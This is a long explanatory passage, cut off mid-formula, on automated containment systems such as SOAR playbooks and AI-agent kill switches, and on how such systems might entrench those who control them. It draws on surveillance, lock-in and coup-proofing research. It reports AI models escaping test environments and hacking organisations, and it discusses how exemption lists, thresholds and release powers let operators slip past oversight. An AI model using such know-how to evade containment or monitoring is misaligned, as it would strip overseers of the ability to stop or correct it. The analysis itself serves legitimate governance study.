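# Automated containment systems and the entrenchment of those who control them

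## What is an automated containment system?

An automated containment system is software that detects a supposed threat and cuts it off under preset rules, without a human deciding each case. The target may be a person, an account, a machine, an organisation or another AI system. Containment means removing the access the target needs to act, either until someone makes a final decision or in place of that decision. Banks use these systems against card fraud, and companies use them against network intruders. AI developers have begun to build them to stop their own models.

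The operator of an automated containment system is whoever can, in practice, set its rules, trigger or block its actions, and release what it has contained. The operator need not legally own anything involved, and might be a government, a company or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Because an operator can quickly and easily stop others from acting, the question arises whether the system entrenches the operator, meaning that it lastingly reduces the chance that others can correct, constrain or replace them. Hardly anyone has studied this question as a whole. Any answer depends on how such systems work, which engineers have worked out in most detail in computer security.

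### From signal to release

The work falls into four steps: collecting signals, classifying them, acting, and reviewing the action so that someone can release the target.

Signals come mostly from logs. Every sign-in, file transfer and blocked connection on a company network leaves a log entry, and a security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers these entries so that software can compare them. A second source is endpoint detection and response (EDR), a small program on each laptop or server that reports which programs are running and what they access. An administrator or other software can also use EDR, through a central console, to stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network.

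Classification turns the stream into alerts. In the usual method, described in Splunk's vendor guide *Automate containment and response actions*, predefined rules sort incoming alerts by severity so that analysts see the worst first. Many products add a statistical model that scores how far an event departs from normal behaviour. Both methods produce a label or a number, and the operator decides in advance what happens at each level.

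To act on alerts, companies use security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software, which connects the SIEM platform, the EDR programs, the firewall and the sign-in service, and runs playbooks across them. A playbook is a sequence of responses to a given kind of alert. In a SOAR product it is code, often drawn as a flowchart in a visual editor, and it can run from start to finish without anyone reading it. *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote under an executive order, instead uses the word for standard procedures that civilian federal agencies are to follow.

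The commands travel through management consoles and programming interfaces. Deepwatch, a security provider, points out that containment therefore doesn't depend on where a device is or who owns it. An outside contractor can isolate someone else's laptop in another country, which is one reason the operator and the owner are so often different parties.

People usually take over for the last steps, review and release. Someone reads the record, decides whether the alert was right, and either restores access or leaves it blocked.

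### One stolen password, minute by minute

The following example is invented, but it uses only common functions of current products. At 02:10, an intruder signs in as a clerk in a firm's accounts department, using a password that malware copied from the clerk's laptop the week before. The firm requires only a password to sign in. The sign-in service logs the event and gives the intruder's browser a session token, a string that the mail, file and payroll systems accept as proof that the user has already signed in.

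By 02:11 the entry has reached the SIEM platform. A sign-in at an odd hour means little by itself, but one rule adds points because the clerk has never worked from that country, and another adds more because the account has started downloading hundreds of files. The total is 85, which is above the firm's threshold of 80 for automatic action.

The alert starts a playbook at 02:12. The software first checks the exemption list, which names the accounts, machines and people the firm has told it not to act on. The clerk isn't on it. The software revokes the session, so the token stops working, and disables the account, so the password stops working too. It does both because many sign-in services keep accepting a token for a while after an administrator disables the account. Then it orders the EDR program to isolate the clerk's laptop, so that the laptop can exchange data only with the security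 console. The password leaked from that laptop and the malware may still be on it, even though the intruder is elsewhere. By 02:13, while everyone at the firm is asleep, a ticket is in the security team's queue.

At 08:45 the clerk opens the laptop, finds that the network, mail and chat are unavailable, and has to search for the help desk's telephone number. An analyst picks up the ticket at 09:30, reads the logs, confirms the intrusion and has a colleague wipe the laptop. Around noon the analyst issues a new password, re-enables the account and lifts the isolation, so release has taken nearly ten hours, compared with about three minutes for containment.

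If the clerk had been travelling and working from a hotel, the logs might have looked the same, and the system would then have run the same playbook. That would have been a false positive, an action against something mistaken for a threat. The clerk would still have had to go through the same help desk and the same analyst to regain access.

### The settings that carry power

Someone had chosen the rules, the number 80, the three actions and the names on the exemption list weeks or years earlier, and nothing that happened that night depended on a new decision. Six settings largely determine how systems of this kind behave.

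- What counts as a threat. In MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the manual for a tool that monitors AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), an administrator can pick ready-made categories such as leaks of personal data, or write a new category in ordinary words. If the administrator adds no rule, the software forwards every request and detects nothing. It has no notion of danger apart from what the operator enters.

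- The alarm threshold. Lowering it catches more real threats and more innocent people, and to change it the operator edits one number. Sample rules from Cohorte AI show how much can hang on such a line: an agent that costs more than $1 a minute gets stopped alone, while a single agent that produces more than 50,000 events brings down every agent in the system.

- The list of permitted actions. A playbook that can only send a warning and one that can disable accounts may rest on identical detection.

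- The exemption list. Every network has accounts that nobody dares to switch off automatically, so the list has honest uses. It also lets whoever edits it place allies, or themselves, beyond the system's reach.

- Access to the logs. Without them a person who has lost access cannot show that the alert was wrong, and an outsider cannot show that alerts fall on some groups more than others. Microsoft advises its cloud customers to keep evidence in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. That protects the record but gives nobody a right to read it.

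- Release authority, the power to end a containment action and restore access. A system with a modest error rate and a slow or unwilling releaser can do more damage than a clumsy one whose mistakes somebody undoes within minutes.

These powers can be divided among different people, but often they aren't. The MuleSoft manual lists a single set of permissions for applying the detection rules, quarantining an agent and restoring it, so one administrator can do all three. In the invented firm, a SOAR administrator could probably have changed the threshold and the exemption list in an afternoon without the clerk knowing.

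### Why people are leaving the individual decision

The main reason to automate containment is speed. ReliaQuest, which sells response services, reports that attackers take an average of 18 minutes after entry to start moving towards other machines. In one case it describes, operators of the Akira ransomware took six. ReliaQuest has a commercial interest in these figures, but even if the true average were an hour, an analyst who first saw an overnight attack the next morning would be far too late.

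AI has made it harder for defenders to keep up with attackers. On 30 November 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert about attack tools in which a language model directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. CISA had by then responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It says the tools exploit the same weaknesses by the same methods as before, but let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more paths at once. CISA tells defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and disabled security tools, and to keep their central logs on a separate platform that intruders cannot tamper with.

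Some in the industry conclude that people should not handle the immediate response to an attack. Scott Orton, chief executive of the security firm Owl Cyber Defense, argues in CyberScoop's *Contain or be contained* that an AI-driven attack on a city's water supply could do harm in milliseconds, while human analysts might not notice it for hours. He wants people to set strategy and boundaries and leave the tactical response to machines. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports similar reactions to the CISA alert. One executive called for government standards on automated containment, and another noted that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight.

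CISA's own advice is narrower than these calls. The agency asks organisations to designate authorised users "to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident". These actions are preauthorised, meaning that somebody has approved them in advance for a class of cases, but people still carry them out. An engineer who gets the alert at 2 a.m. does not need to wake a manager, but has to look at the case and issue the command, and can hold back if something seems wrong. In the clerk's case the actions were also preauthorised, but no engineer was there, and only that arrangement is automated containment in the strict sense.

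Some products sold as "kill switches" are automated and others are not. Okta's version for AI agents requires an administrator to disable the agent by hand, and policy violations or odd behaviour do not trigger it. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes software that automatically disables an agent when one record sets off the same agent task more often than a daily limit allows. The danger there is a wasteful bill, which shows how loosely "threat" can be understood. Some organisations involve a person but make containment the default. At OpenAI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, responders must pause an agent's activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

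The US government's guidance for AI developers goes further towards automatic action than the CISA alert did. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the government now calls "super intelligence" agents. The agencies advise developers to write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, build "infrastructure for automated enforcement", and be able to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly. Developers should also verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume.

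The central definition in these practices is that of an incident, which is a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's "explicit or implicit policies". This makes the operator's own wishes, including unwritten ones, the standard, which bears on who holds power. That standard is sensible for testing an experimental model, because somebody has to set the bounds, but the same definition would serve an operator with bad aims equally well.

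People still have a role in automated containment. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want executives personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because their tests produce more data than people can read. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST, lists revising NIST's general guidelines on incident response as future work.

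Acting quickly can also backfire. An older joint advisory from government agencies, summarised by Security Magazine, warned that defenders who act too early can tip off an intruder, who then changes tactics. Resetting one password may achieve little against someone who holds several. Even a correct alert can lead to a harmful action. Tines, a seller of automation software, gives the example of a suspicious account that supports payment processing. Disabling it might stop a thief but also prevent customers from paying. Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to work out before any incident what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

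Tines surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners for *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), an article it sponsored in Cybersecurity Dive. 64% used AI to detect threats, 26% used it to contain them, and 91% planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. The sample is small, and Tines has an interest in the answer. The survey also leaves out playbooks that contain no AI, so it cannot show how common automated containment is. It does suggest that practitioners trust software to detect threats well before they trust it to act on them.

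### How finely an operator can aim

With older emergency stops, an administrator might have had to shut down a server and every healthy program on it to halt one misbehaving program. Newer tools can be more selective. In its announcement of Agent Kill Switch, Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft says the product can intervene at the level of a single request, a session (such as one conversation), an individual agent, or an entire tenant, which is a customer's whole account on a shared service.

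The stop works at the gateways through which agents reach their language models. Each agent has a verified identity, and once an administrator quarantines that identity, every gateway running the policy blocks the agent's traffic. MuleSoft says neighbouring agents will also reject its requests, so retried and rerouted requests fail. One command restores the agent to its previous state. The system keeps a tamper-evident record of who made each intervention, when, and at what scope.

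According to the manual, the product's software flags an agent, and a person must then read the agent's history and decide whether to quarantine it or clear the flags. The product is therefore not an automated containment system, despite its name. Replacing the reviewer with a rule would be a small technical change, though, and the product would be just as precise.

Precise containment spares bystanders, which is MuleSoft's selling point and a real improvement over shutting everyone down. It also makes containment easier to justify. MuleSoft argues that acting early on a suspicion becomes rational because a mistake causes only seconds of downtime. That holds if somebody notices the mistake at once and is willing to press the restore button. The clerk in the example waited until noon, even though the employer wanted the account working again. A stop that hits one account may also draw a complaint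 from only one person, while a broad outage draws complaints from everybody.

### The same steps outside computer security

Benefit offices, internet filters and police forces use different tools, but the sequence is recognisable, and so are the settings.

To look for fraud, a benefit office matches claims against tax, employment and bank records. Software flags the claims that don't match or gives each one a risk score. Above some threshold, the office suspends the payment, in some systems without a caseworker reviewing the claim first. It releases the payment when a caseworker or an appeal body accepts the claimant's explanation. Until then, the claimant goes without that income and still owes rent, even if the alert was wrong.

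Internet filtering comes closest to the pure automatic case, because no official could inspect each connection by hand. Equipment at a provider or a national gateway reads the address a user requests, and in some countries the words in unencrypted traffic, and checks them against a list. If it finds a match, it drops the connection or sends the user to a warning page. Whoever edits the list decides what is blocked. Release means removing an entry from the list, but a user who sees only a page that fails to load may not realise it is blocked, and so may not ask for its release.

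In policing, automated systems usually handle classification and leave the decision to act to a person. A roadside camera reads a number plate, and software finds it on a list of wanted vehicles and alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the car. The officer can reread the plate and see if the camera confused an 8 with a B. An automated border gate leaves less room for such a check, because it stays shut when a passport matches a watch list, and the traveller has to wait for someone with the authority to open it.

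## How could such a system entrench its operator?

An operator is entrenched when others can do little to remove or restrain them, which is different from having power over others. A head of security who can cut off any employee within minutes has power, but isn't entrenched if the board can dismiss them the next morning. A junior administrator who alone knows the passwords to the backups has little say in anything, yet the firm may not dare to dismiss them.

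Measuring how much control other people lose doesn't measure how entrenched the operator is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), an analysis of what control means, accepts that people in power can narrow everyone else's options, for instance by restricting speech. But it adds that control isn't always zero-sum and that several parties can lose it at once. A faulty rule that disables every account in a firm, including the security team's, locks the staff out without making the operator any harder to remove.

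A fair test is whether others are less likely to be able to correct or replace the operator when the system is automated than when people do the same task. Bank clerks can also freeze a critic's account, and police can arrest an opposition leader without any software, so the ability to do these things doesn't by itself show that automation entrenches the operator. Automation will sometimes help the critic, since software that applies a published rule and logs every action may leave better evidence than an official acting on a hunch.

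States watched their citizens long before AI, but according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has dramatically cut the cost and labour of doing so on a large scale. If a government can afford to watch a thousand people with officers but a million with software, a comparison of human and automated surveillance should use those two numbers, because no government would have hired enough officers to watch a million.

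### Six links between containment and entrenchment

Suppose that the clerk, rather than a thief with the clerk's password, had been using the account in the earlier example. The clerk was in a foreign hotel at 2 a.m., copying invoices that showed the head of security taking bribes from a supplier. The system would run the same playbook. The argument that this would entrench the head of security rests on six claims, each of which could be false.

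An operator who decides what counts as a threat can use the system against critics. For example, a rule against bulk copying catches whistleblowers as well as thieves, even if no rule mentions whistleblowers, because both copy many files at odd hours. This works only if the operator can write or widen the rules alone. It doesn't work where someone else sets them, such as a legislature that lists the only grounds for blocking a website, or where the rules are too narrow to cover critics.

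The system also acts before anyone can object. The clerk loses access within three minutes and can complain, at best, the next morning. This delay is decisive if the head of security can delete the invoices at eight and the audit committee meets at nine, but it matters little if the clerk could just as well present them next month. Human enforcers often act first too, as when police arrest a suspect before trial, so automation differs mainly in its speed and in how many people it can reach at once. A quick review by someone independent would remove the operator's advantage from acting first, as would an action narrow enough that the clerk could still write to the auditors.

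If a containment block has no end date, and the operator or someone who reports to the operator has the authority to lift it, delay favours the operator. The block stays in place even if the operator never justifies it or responds to objections. If it expired after 24 hours unless an outsider renewed it, the operator would have to make a case for keeping it.

Operators can put themselves on the exemption list so that the system won't contain them. This works only if nobody else controls the list or sees changes to it. Tamper-proof logs would record such changes, but somebody outside the security team would have to read them. Operators with release authority may not need the list, because if they set off an alarm, they can restore their own access in a minute.

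Attempts to organise against the operator can also trigger the system. If the clerk sends the invoices to twenty colleagues from a private address, the mail filter may quarantine all twenty messages as a leak of confidential data. At the level of a state, *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how surveillance feeds predictive policing, in which software forecasts where trouble will come from, which allows a government to repress opposition in advance. The claim that the system can block organising is probably central to the argument, because an operator who can silence one critic may still fall to a hundred who act together if they can find one another. The claim assumes that organising leaves traces, that software can distinguish them from ordinary conversation, and that no law stops the system from targeting such activity. It fails when people meet in person or when courts protect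 union business, and it may fail when so many people take part that containing them would bring the firm or the country to a halt.

Over time, people come to depend on the protection. After two years without a serious breach, the board is reluctant to disturb anything the head of security runs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, suggest that taking part in society might one day require AI systems that a handful of corporations control. The market is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites 2025 figures in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. But a firm can depend on a system without depending on its operator. If the board can hire a new head of security and hand over the passwords, it keeps the protection. Dependence entrenches the operator when the firm cannot keep the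 system without them, either because nobody else has the passwords or understands the system, or because the operator also supplies it.

Even if all six claims are true, the operator could still be easy to remove if the means of removal lie outside the system. The clerk can send the invoices to the chair of the board by post. Shareholders who vote on paper can still vote if the sign-in service blocks them. Removal is much harder in a firm or a state that handles its complaints, meetings and votes on systems that one operator can block.

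### What better detection does to a group

Simple arithmetic shows how much the claim about organising depends on detection rates. Suppose that a challenge to the operator, such as a strike or a planned leak to the press, needs n people to stay undetected for T days, and that each of them has a chance p of detection on any given day. One person gets through one day with probability 1 − p. If the detections are independent, the whole group gets through the whole period with probability

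(1 − p)^(nT).

For 100 people and 30 days, nT is 3,000. If p is 0.0001 (one in ten thousand), the challenge has about a 74% chance of surviving. If p is 0.001, the chance is about 5%. Each member's own chance of getting through the month falls only from 99.7% to 97%, but the group fares much worse because the challenge fails if any member is unlucky on any day.

The formula uses only the product of size and time, so ten people at the higher detection rate are exactly as likely to go undetected as a hundred at the lower one. Better detection should therefore hurt broad, slow movements more than small, fast ones. By this formula, an operator could become quite safe from a mass strike but remain exposed to three colleagues who quickly agree to act together.

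Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used nearly the same formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He used three exposed cases (the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and a scandal over FBI forensics) to estimate the chance that any one participant would reveal the secret. His estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per year. Even the highest is less than one in a million per day, roughly 150 times below the lower rate in the example above. However, the people in his cases mainly had to fear leaks from their own side, while challengers have someone looking for them. His figures therefore can't supply a value of p for challengers, and the two values used here are illustrations.

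An operator who replaces staff with software has fewer people who might leak its secrets or refuse an order. PRISM, one of Grimes's cases, involved up to 30,000 people and was exposed after six years. At the leak rate Grimes estimates, a programme of that size has an even chance of exposure within six years, and one that needs only 300 people has a chance below 1%.

Grimes later applied the model to claims about COVID-19 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which states the model's assumptions. Each participant's chance of causing a leak stays constant, leaks are independent, and one leak is enough to end the secret. The model of a challenge rests on the same assumptions, all of which are doubtful.

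Detections are unlikely to be independent, because members of a group share habits and tools, and assuming independence makes the operator look stronger than it is. Suppose all 100 members use one messaging app, and there is a 50% chance that the operator can read it. If it can, p is 0.002; otherwise, p is zero. The average is still 0.001, but the challenge now has about a 50% chance of surviving, because in half of the cases nobody is ever at risk.

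A fixed p is just as artificial. People grow more careful after the first arrest, and the operator adjusts the rules after the first escape, so p could rise or fall. The size of the group changes too. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) amended his equations for groups that grow or shrink, though the results for a constant group stood. If a challenge starts with 4 people and grows steadily to 100 over the month, its members run the risk for about 1,560 person-days instead of 3,000, and at the higher rate its chance of surviving is 21% instead of 5%.

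The assumption that a single detection ends the effort matters most. At a p of 0.001, the group should expect about three detections in the month. If it can lose up to five members and carry on, its chance of success rises from 5% to about 92%. Many real challenges are even harder to defeat. A lawsuit or an election campaign is public, and detecting it achieves nothing unless the operator can also stop it. The steep fall from 74% to 5% therefore applies to places where opposition has to hide and one discovery ends the whole effort. Even there, whether automation entrenches the operator depends on whether it raises p above what informers and detectives achieved before.

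### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The best-known argument for building such a capacity is about preventing catastrophe, not keeping rulers in office. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people in today's population.

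His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless states become far better at stopping individuals before they act and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

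To show what prevention might require, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches it and decides whether to speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, a figure he assumes rather than derives from a costed design, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He expects that savings on ordinary crime would more than pay for it.

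An officer decides each case in the Panopticon, so it isn't strictly an automated containment system. Some of Bostrom's other measures come closer. He imagines a state that imprisons people whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that after losing a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In a milder version, the state would only bar people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need for an attack. A risk score could trigger this form of containment with no officer involved.

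Bostrom himself acknowledges that better tools of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never let anyone try an alternative. In a note he considers a centralised AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance. Such a force would remove the fear of revolt that now helps deter rulers from killing large parts of their own populations, although he adds that so secure a ruler would also have less reason to kill. Leaving the system switched off until an emergency doesn't remove the risk, because whoever later came to power could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He weighs this against the risk of waiting to build a surveillance system, which takes years, when instructions for a new weapon might spread in days.

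Bostrom suggests a safeguard called "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each decision-maker receives only the information they need. One variant would send anonymised footage to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten voted to investigate. This would prevent any single operator from deciding alone what counts as a threat. Bostrom leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work in practice, and concedes that someone might subvert even a well-meant project.

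Bostrom also gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which critics often miss, according to a reply to the forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*. His argument supports only the capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it doesn't justify a system aimed at ordinary opposition. But the same cameras and classifiers would serve both purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI surveillance could help an authoritarian government identify dissenters, and could also help stop bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. Which of these happens depends on who defines a threat, and Bostrom's argument doesn't settle that.

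### Could it last indefinitely?

Other writers ask how long an entrenched regime could last. They use the term lock-in, and *What is lock-in?* compares their several definitions. On a broad definition, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a single highest authority, run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose values never change. Entrenchment requires much less. A minister or chief executive who stays ten years longer than others would have allowed is entrenched, even though this settles nothing about the distant future.

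Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the strongest claim about duration in *AGI and lock-in* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values without error, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Human supporters waver, age and die, so no regime can count on them forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a regime staffed by AI could save a copy of a model that had proved loyal and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. They compare this with constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy a text unchanged. They also think a stable global totalitarian regime would be a grave matter even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. The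 test for entrenchment is likewise how far the chance of removal has fallen, and that chance doesn't have to reach zero.

The argument for lock-in rests on what future technology might permit, and showing that lock-in is feasible doesn't show that it is likely. Before the 2022 paper appeared, Holden Karnofsky, a proponent of the argument, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He noted that there was no in-depth technical report to support it, only informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper gave a fuller argument, but nobody can yet observe a regime of the kind it describes.

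Grey and Segerie appeal to history instead. The abolition of slavery and votes for women both required people to change existing power structures, through social movements, democratic processes or occasionally revolution. If earlier rulers had had perfect surveillance and automated enforcement, they suggest, many such advances might never have happened. That is plausible, but it depends largely on the surveillance being perfect. In the detection model, this means a p close to 1, at which no hidden group of any size survives a day. If surveillance is merely good, the outcome depends on factors the model leaves out, such as whether a movement can lose members and continue.

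The clearest objection to this line of thought comes from Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They agree that surveillance, prediction and automated decisions can expand the influence of whoever controls them, but argue that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. In their view, anyone who claims that it does must explain why the available means of correction would fail, and evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. They apply the same standard to delegation. People often hand decisions to machines while keeping the ability to contest the results, replace the system or take the decisions back. Only the permanent loss of those abilities would count as disempowerment in their sense, and even a long interruption doesn't prove that a loss is permanent.

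Their standard is stricter than the question of entrenchment requires, because it concerns humanity permanently losing its influence, and an operator can become much harder to remove without that happening. But their demand for a mechanism still applies. Anyone who claims that a containment system has entrenched its operator has to name the people who could otherwise have removed that operator and explain what now prevents them. In the clerk's firm those people are the board, who can still meet when a laptop in the accounts department is isolated.

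## What check disappears when machines replace human enforcers?

If a company's board votes to dismiss the head of security, the security staff still have to take back the passwords. The head of security can keep control only if enough of them ignore the board and keep obeying their old boss. A president who refuses to leave after losing an election is in the same position. Every ruler needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to arrest protesters, read mail and freeze bank accounts, and any of them might refuse.

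Automated containment systems take over some of the work of human enforcers. How much that changes depends on what rulers have had to give enforcers in return for their cooperation, and how often enforcers have refused to cooperate. Political scientists have studied this mostly in dictatorships and mostly in armies, so their findings apply to software only by analogy.

### Guards strong enough to remove the ruler

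Dictators normally leave everyday repression to the police and specialised agencies, which don't have the personnel, equipment or training to put down tens of thousands of protesters (Svolik 2012, *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*). A dictator needs the army to do that, but the weapons and privileges that let soldiers crush an uprising also let them overthrow the ruler. This problem is known as the guardianship dilemma, because weakening the army to reduce the risk of a coup makes the ruler more vulnerable to everyone else. Coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015).

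Soldiers can therefore demand concessions in return for their help, and they can demand more when the ruler needs them more. Tunisia's presidents kept their army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, so they had little to fear from their generals. But when protests overwhelmed President Ben Ali's police in the winter of 2010–11, the army chief defied his order to assist them, and Ben Ali fled. Cuba's governments in the 1930s, by contrast, could not keep order without the army. When President Gómez vetoed a bill in 1936 that would have given the army a larger role in rural education, the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him, and Congress complied for fear of a coup.

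Between these extremes, soldiers and governments test each other's resolve. Svolik gives the example of Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, who was popular when he forced out an army chief in 1998. Sharif was no longer popular when he tried to dismiss the next chief in 1999, and he lost office in a coup. Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013) supports this account with a formal model and data on military interventions, which were most likely where the threat from the population was neither small nor overwhelming.

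McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma as usually stated is wrong. A general who plans a coup has to win twice, first against the ruler's defences and then against the enemy that the army was supposed to hold off. In their model, a force with resources m and a commander of competence θ beats an opponent with resources M with probability θm/(θm + M). Let P be the general's chance of beating the ruler, whose resources are set at 1, and Q the chance of beating the outside threat. A loyal general keeps a benefit b if the regime survives, a successful usurper gets 1, and attempting a coup costs c. Loyalty is then worth bQ on average and a coup PQ − c, so the general stays loyal as long as

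Q(P − b) ≤ c.

For example, let θ be 1, m be 4, b be 0.5 and c be 0.1, so that P is 0.8. Against a threat of size 1, Q is also 0.8, the left side is 0.24, and the general rebels. Against a threat of size 12, Q drops to 0.25 and the left side drops to 0.075. The general stays loyal because the enemy would probably destroy the government after a coup, leaving little to gain from seizing it.

McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows how large the threat is can always keep the army loyal with some combination of rewards and restraints, though this sometimes weakens it as a fighting force. When the generals know more about the threat than the ruler does, the ruler may overestimate it and give them enough resources to make a coup worthwhile. Surveillance that gives a ruler as much information about the threat as the generals have therefore makes the ruler safer from them, even if it replaces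 nobody.

McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises. That finding fits their model, but it also fits Svolik's account, in which an army the government can't do without gets what it wants by asking and doesn't need a coup. A low number of coups therefore doesn't show that the ruler is in charge.

Counting coups also misses the soldiers who stay in their barracks instead of defending the ruler. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because they may stand aside in this way. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little motive to save the old one, and only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite can make them loyal. Some rulers instead secure loyalty by sharing power, which means giving up part of what the army was protecting. In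 *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that regimes founded by rebels last long because of credible bargains between the leader and the commanders who fought alongside them.

### Coup-proofing and its costs

Coup-proofing is what rulers do to stop their own armed forces and security services from removing them. The standard account, *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), examines Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad carried out the last and was still in power when Quinlivan wrote, almost thirty years later.

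All three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to people with a personal stake in the ruler's survival, such as his relatives and members of his tribe or religious minority. The size of these groups limits this method. Quinlivan estimates that an orderly country needs about 2 police officers per 1,000 inhabitants and a country in serious internal conflict up to 20, as in Northern Ireland. The Alawites, the minority to which Asad belonged, made up 12% of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 members per 1,000 inhabitants. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1% of Iraq's population and could fill only a small part of such a force.

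Rulers also build a second army to check the first. It must be able to fight off disloyal units near the capital, though not necessarily to win a civil war, and it should answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command. The Saudi National Guard, recruited from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder in 1929, has garrisons between the capital and the regular army. Several security agencies with overlapping duties watch the army and one another. Quinlivan's list of measures also includes professional training for the regular army and the money to fund them all.

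A guard force can become a danger to the ruler it protects. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from roughly one brigade in 1980 to twenty-eight during the war with Iran, by which time it had to recruit far beyond Saddam's circle. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam created a Special Republican Guard to protect the regime from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

How well coup-proofing works depends on how success is measured. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with other forces, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*. But *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that while coups became rarer and rulers gained time, rulers still faced a considerable risk of eventually falling to one.

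This protection against coups weakens rulers' other defences. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, studied authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and argues that coup-proofing is more likely to contribute to rebellion when the risk of a coup is high, because leaders then hesitate to send their best units away. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), finds that it also weakens intelligence. A ruler who mainly fears a coup splits the secret police into rival agencies and staffs them from a narrow group. The agencies then hoard information and know little about most of the population, so they can't identify real opponents and instead use violence more widely. Violence fell in Taiwan after the government unified its competing agencies in the 1950s, and rose in the Philippines as President Marcos divided his and filled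 them with loyalists.

Security agencies can fail a ruler without planning a coup. Dragu and Przeworski, in *Preventive Repression* (2018), model an agency that stops opponents from organising and can exploit this position by using political influence to take a larger share of the ruler's income, or by profiting from corruption. They find that the ruler is more likely to survive if the agency can only use political influence than if it can also engage in corruption.

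Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, calculate how much a self-interested agency would spend on protecting the ruler. If it receives a budget B, it spends

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ),

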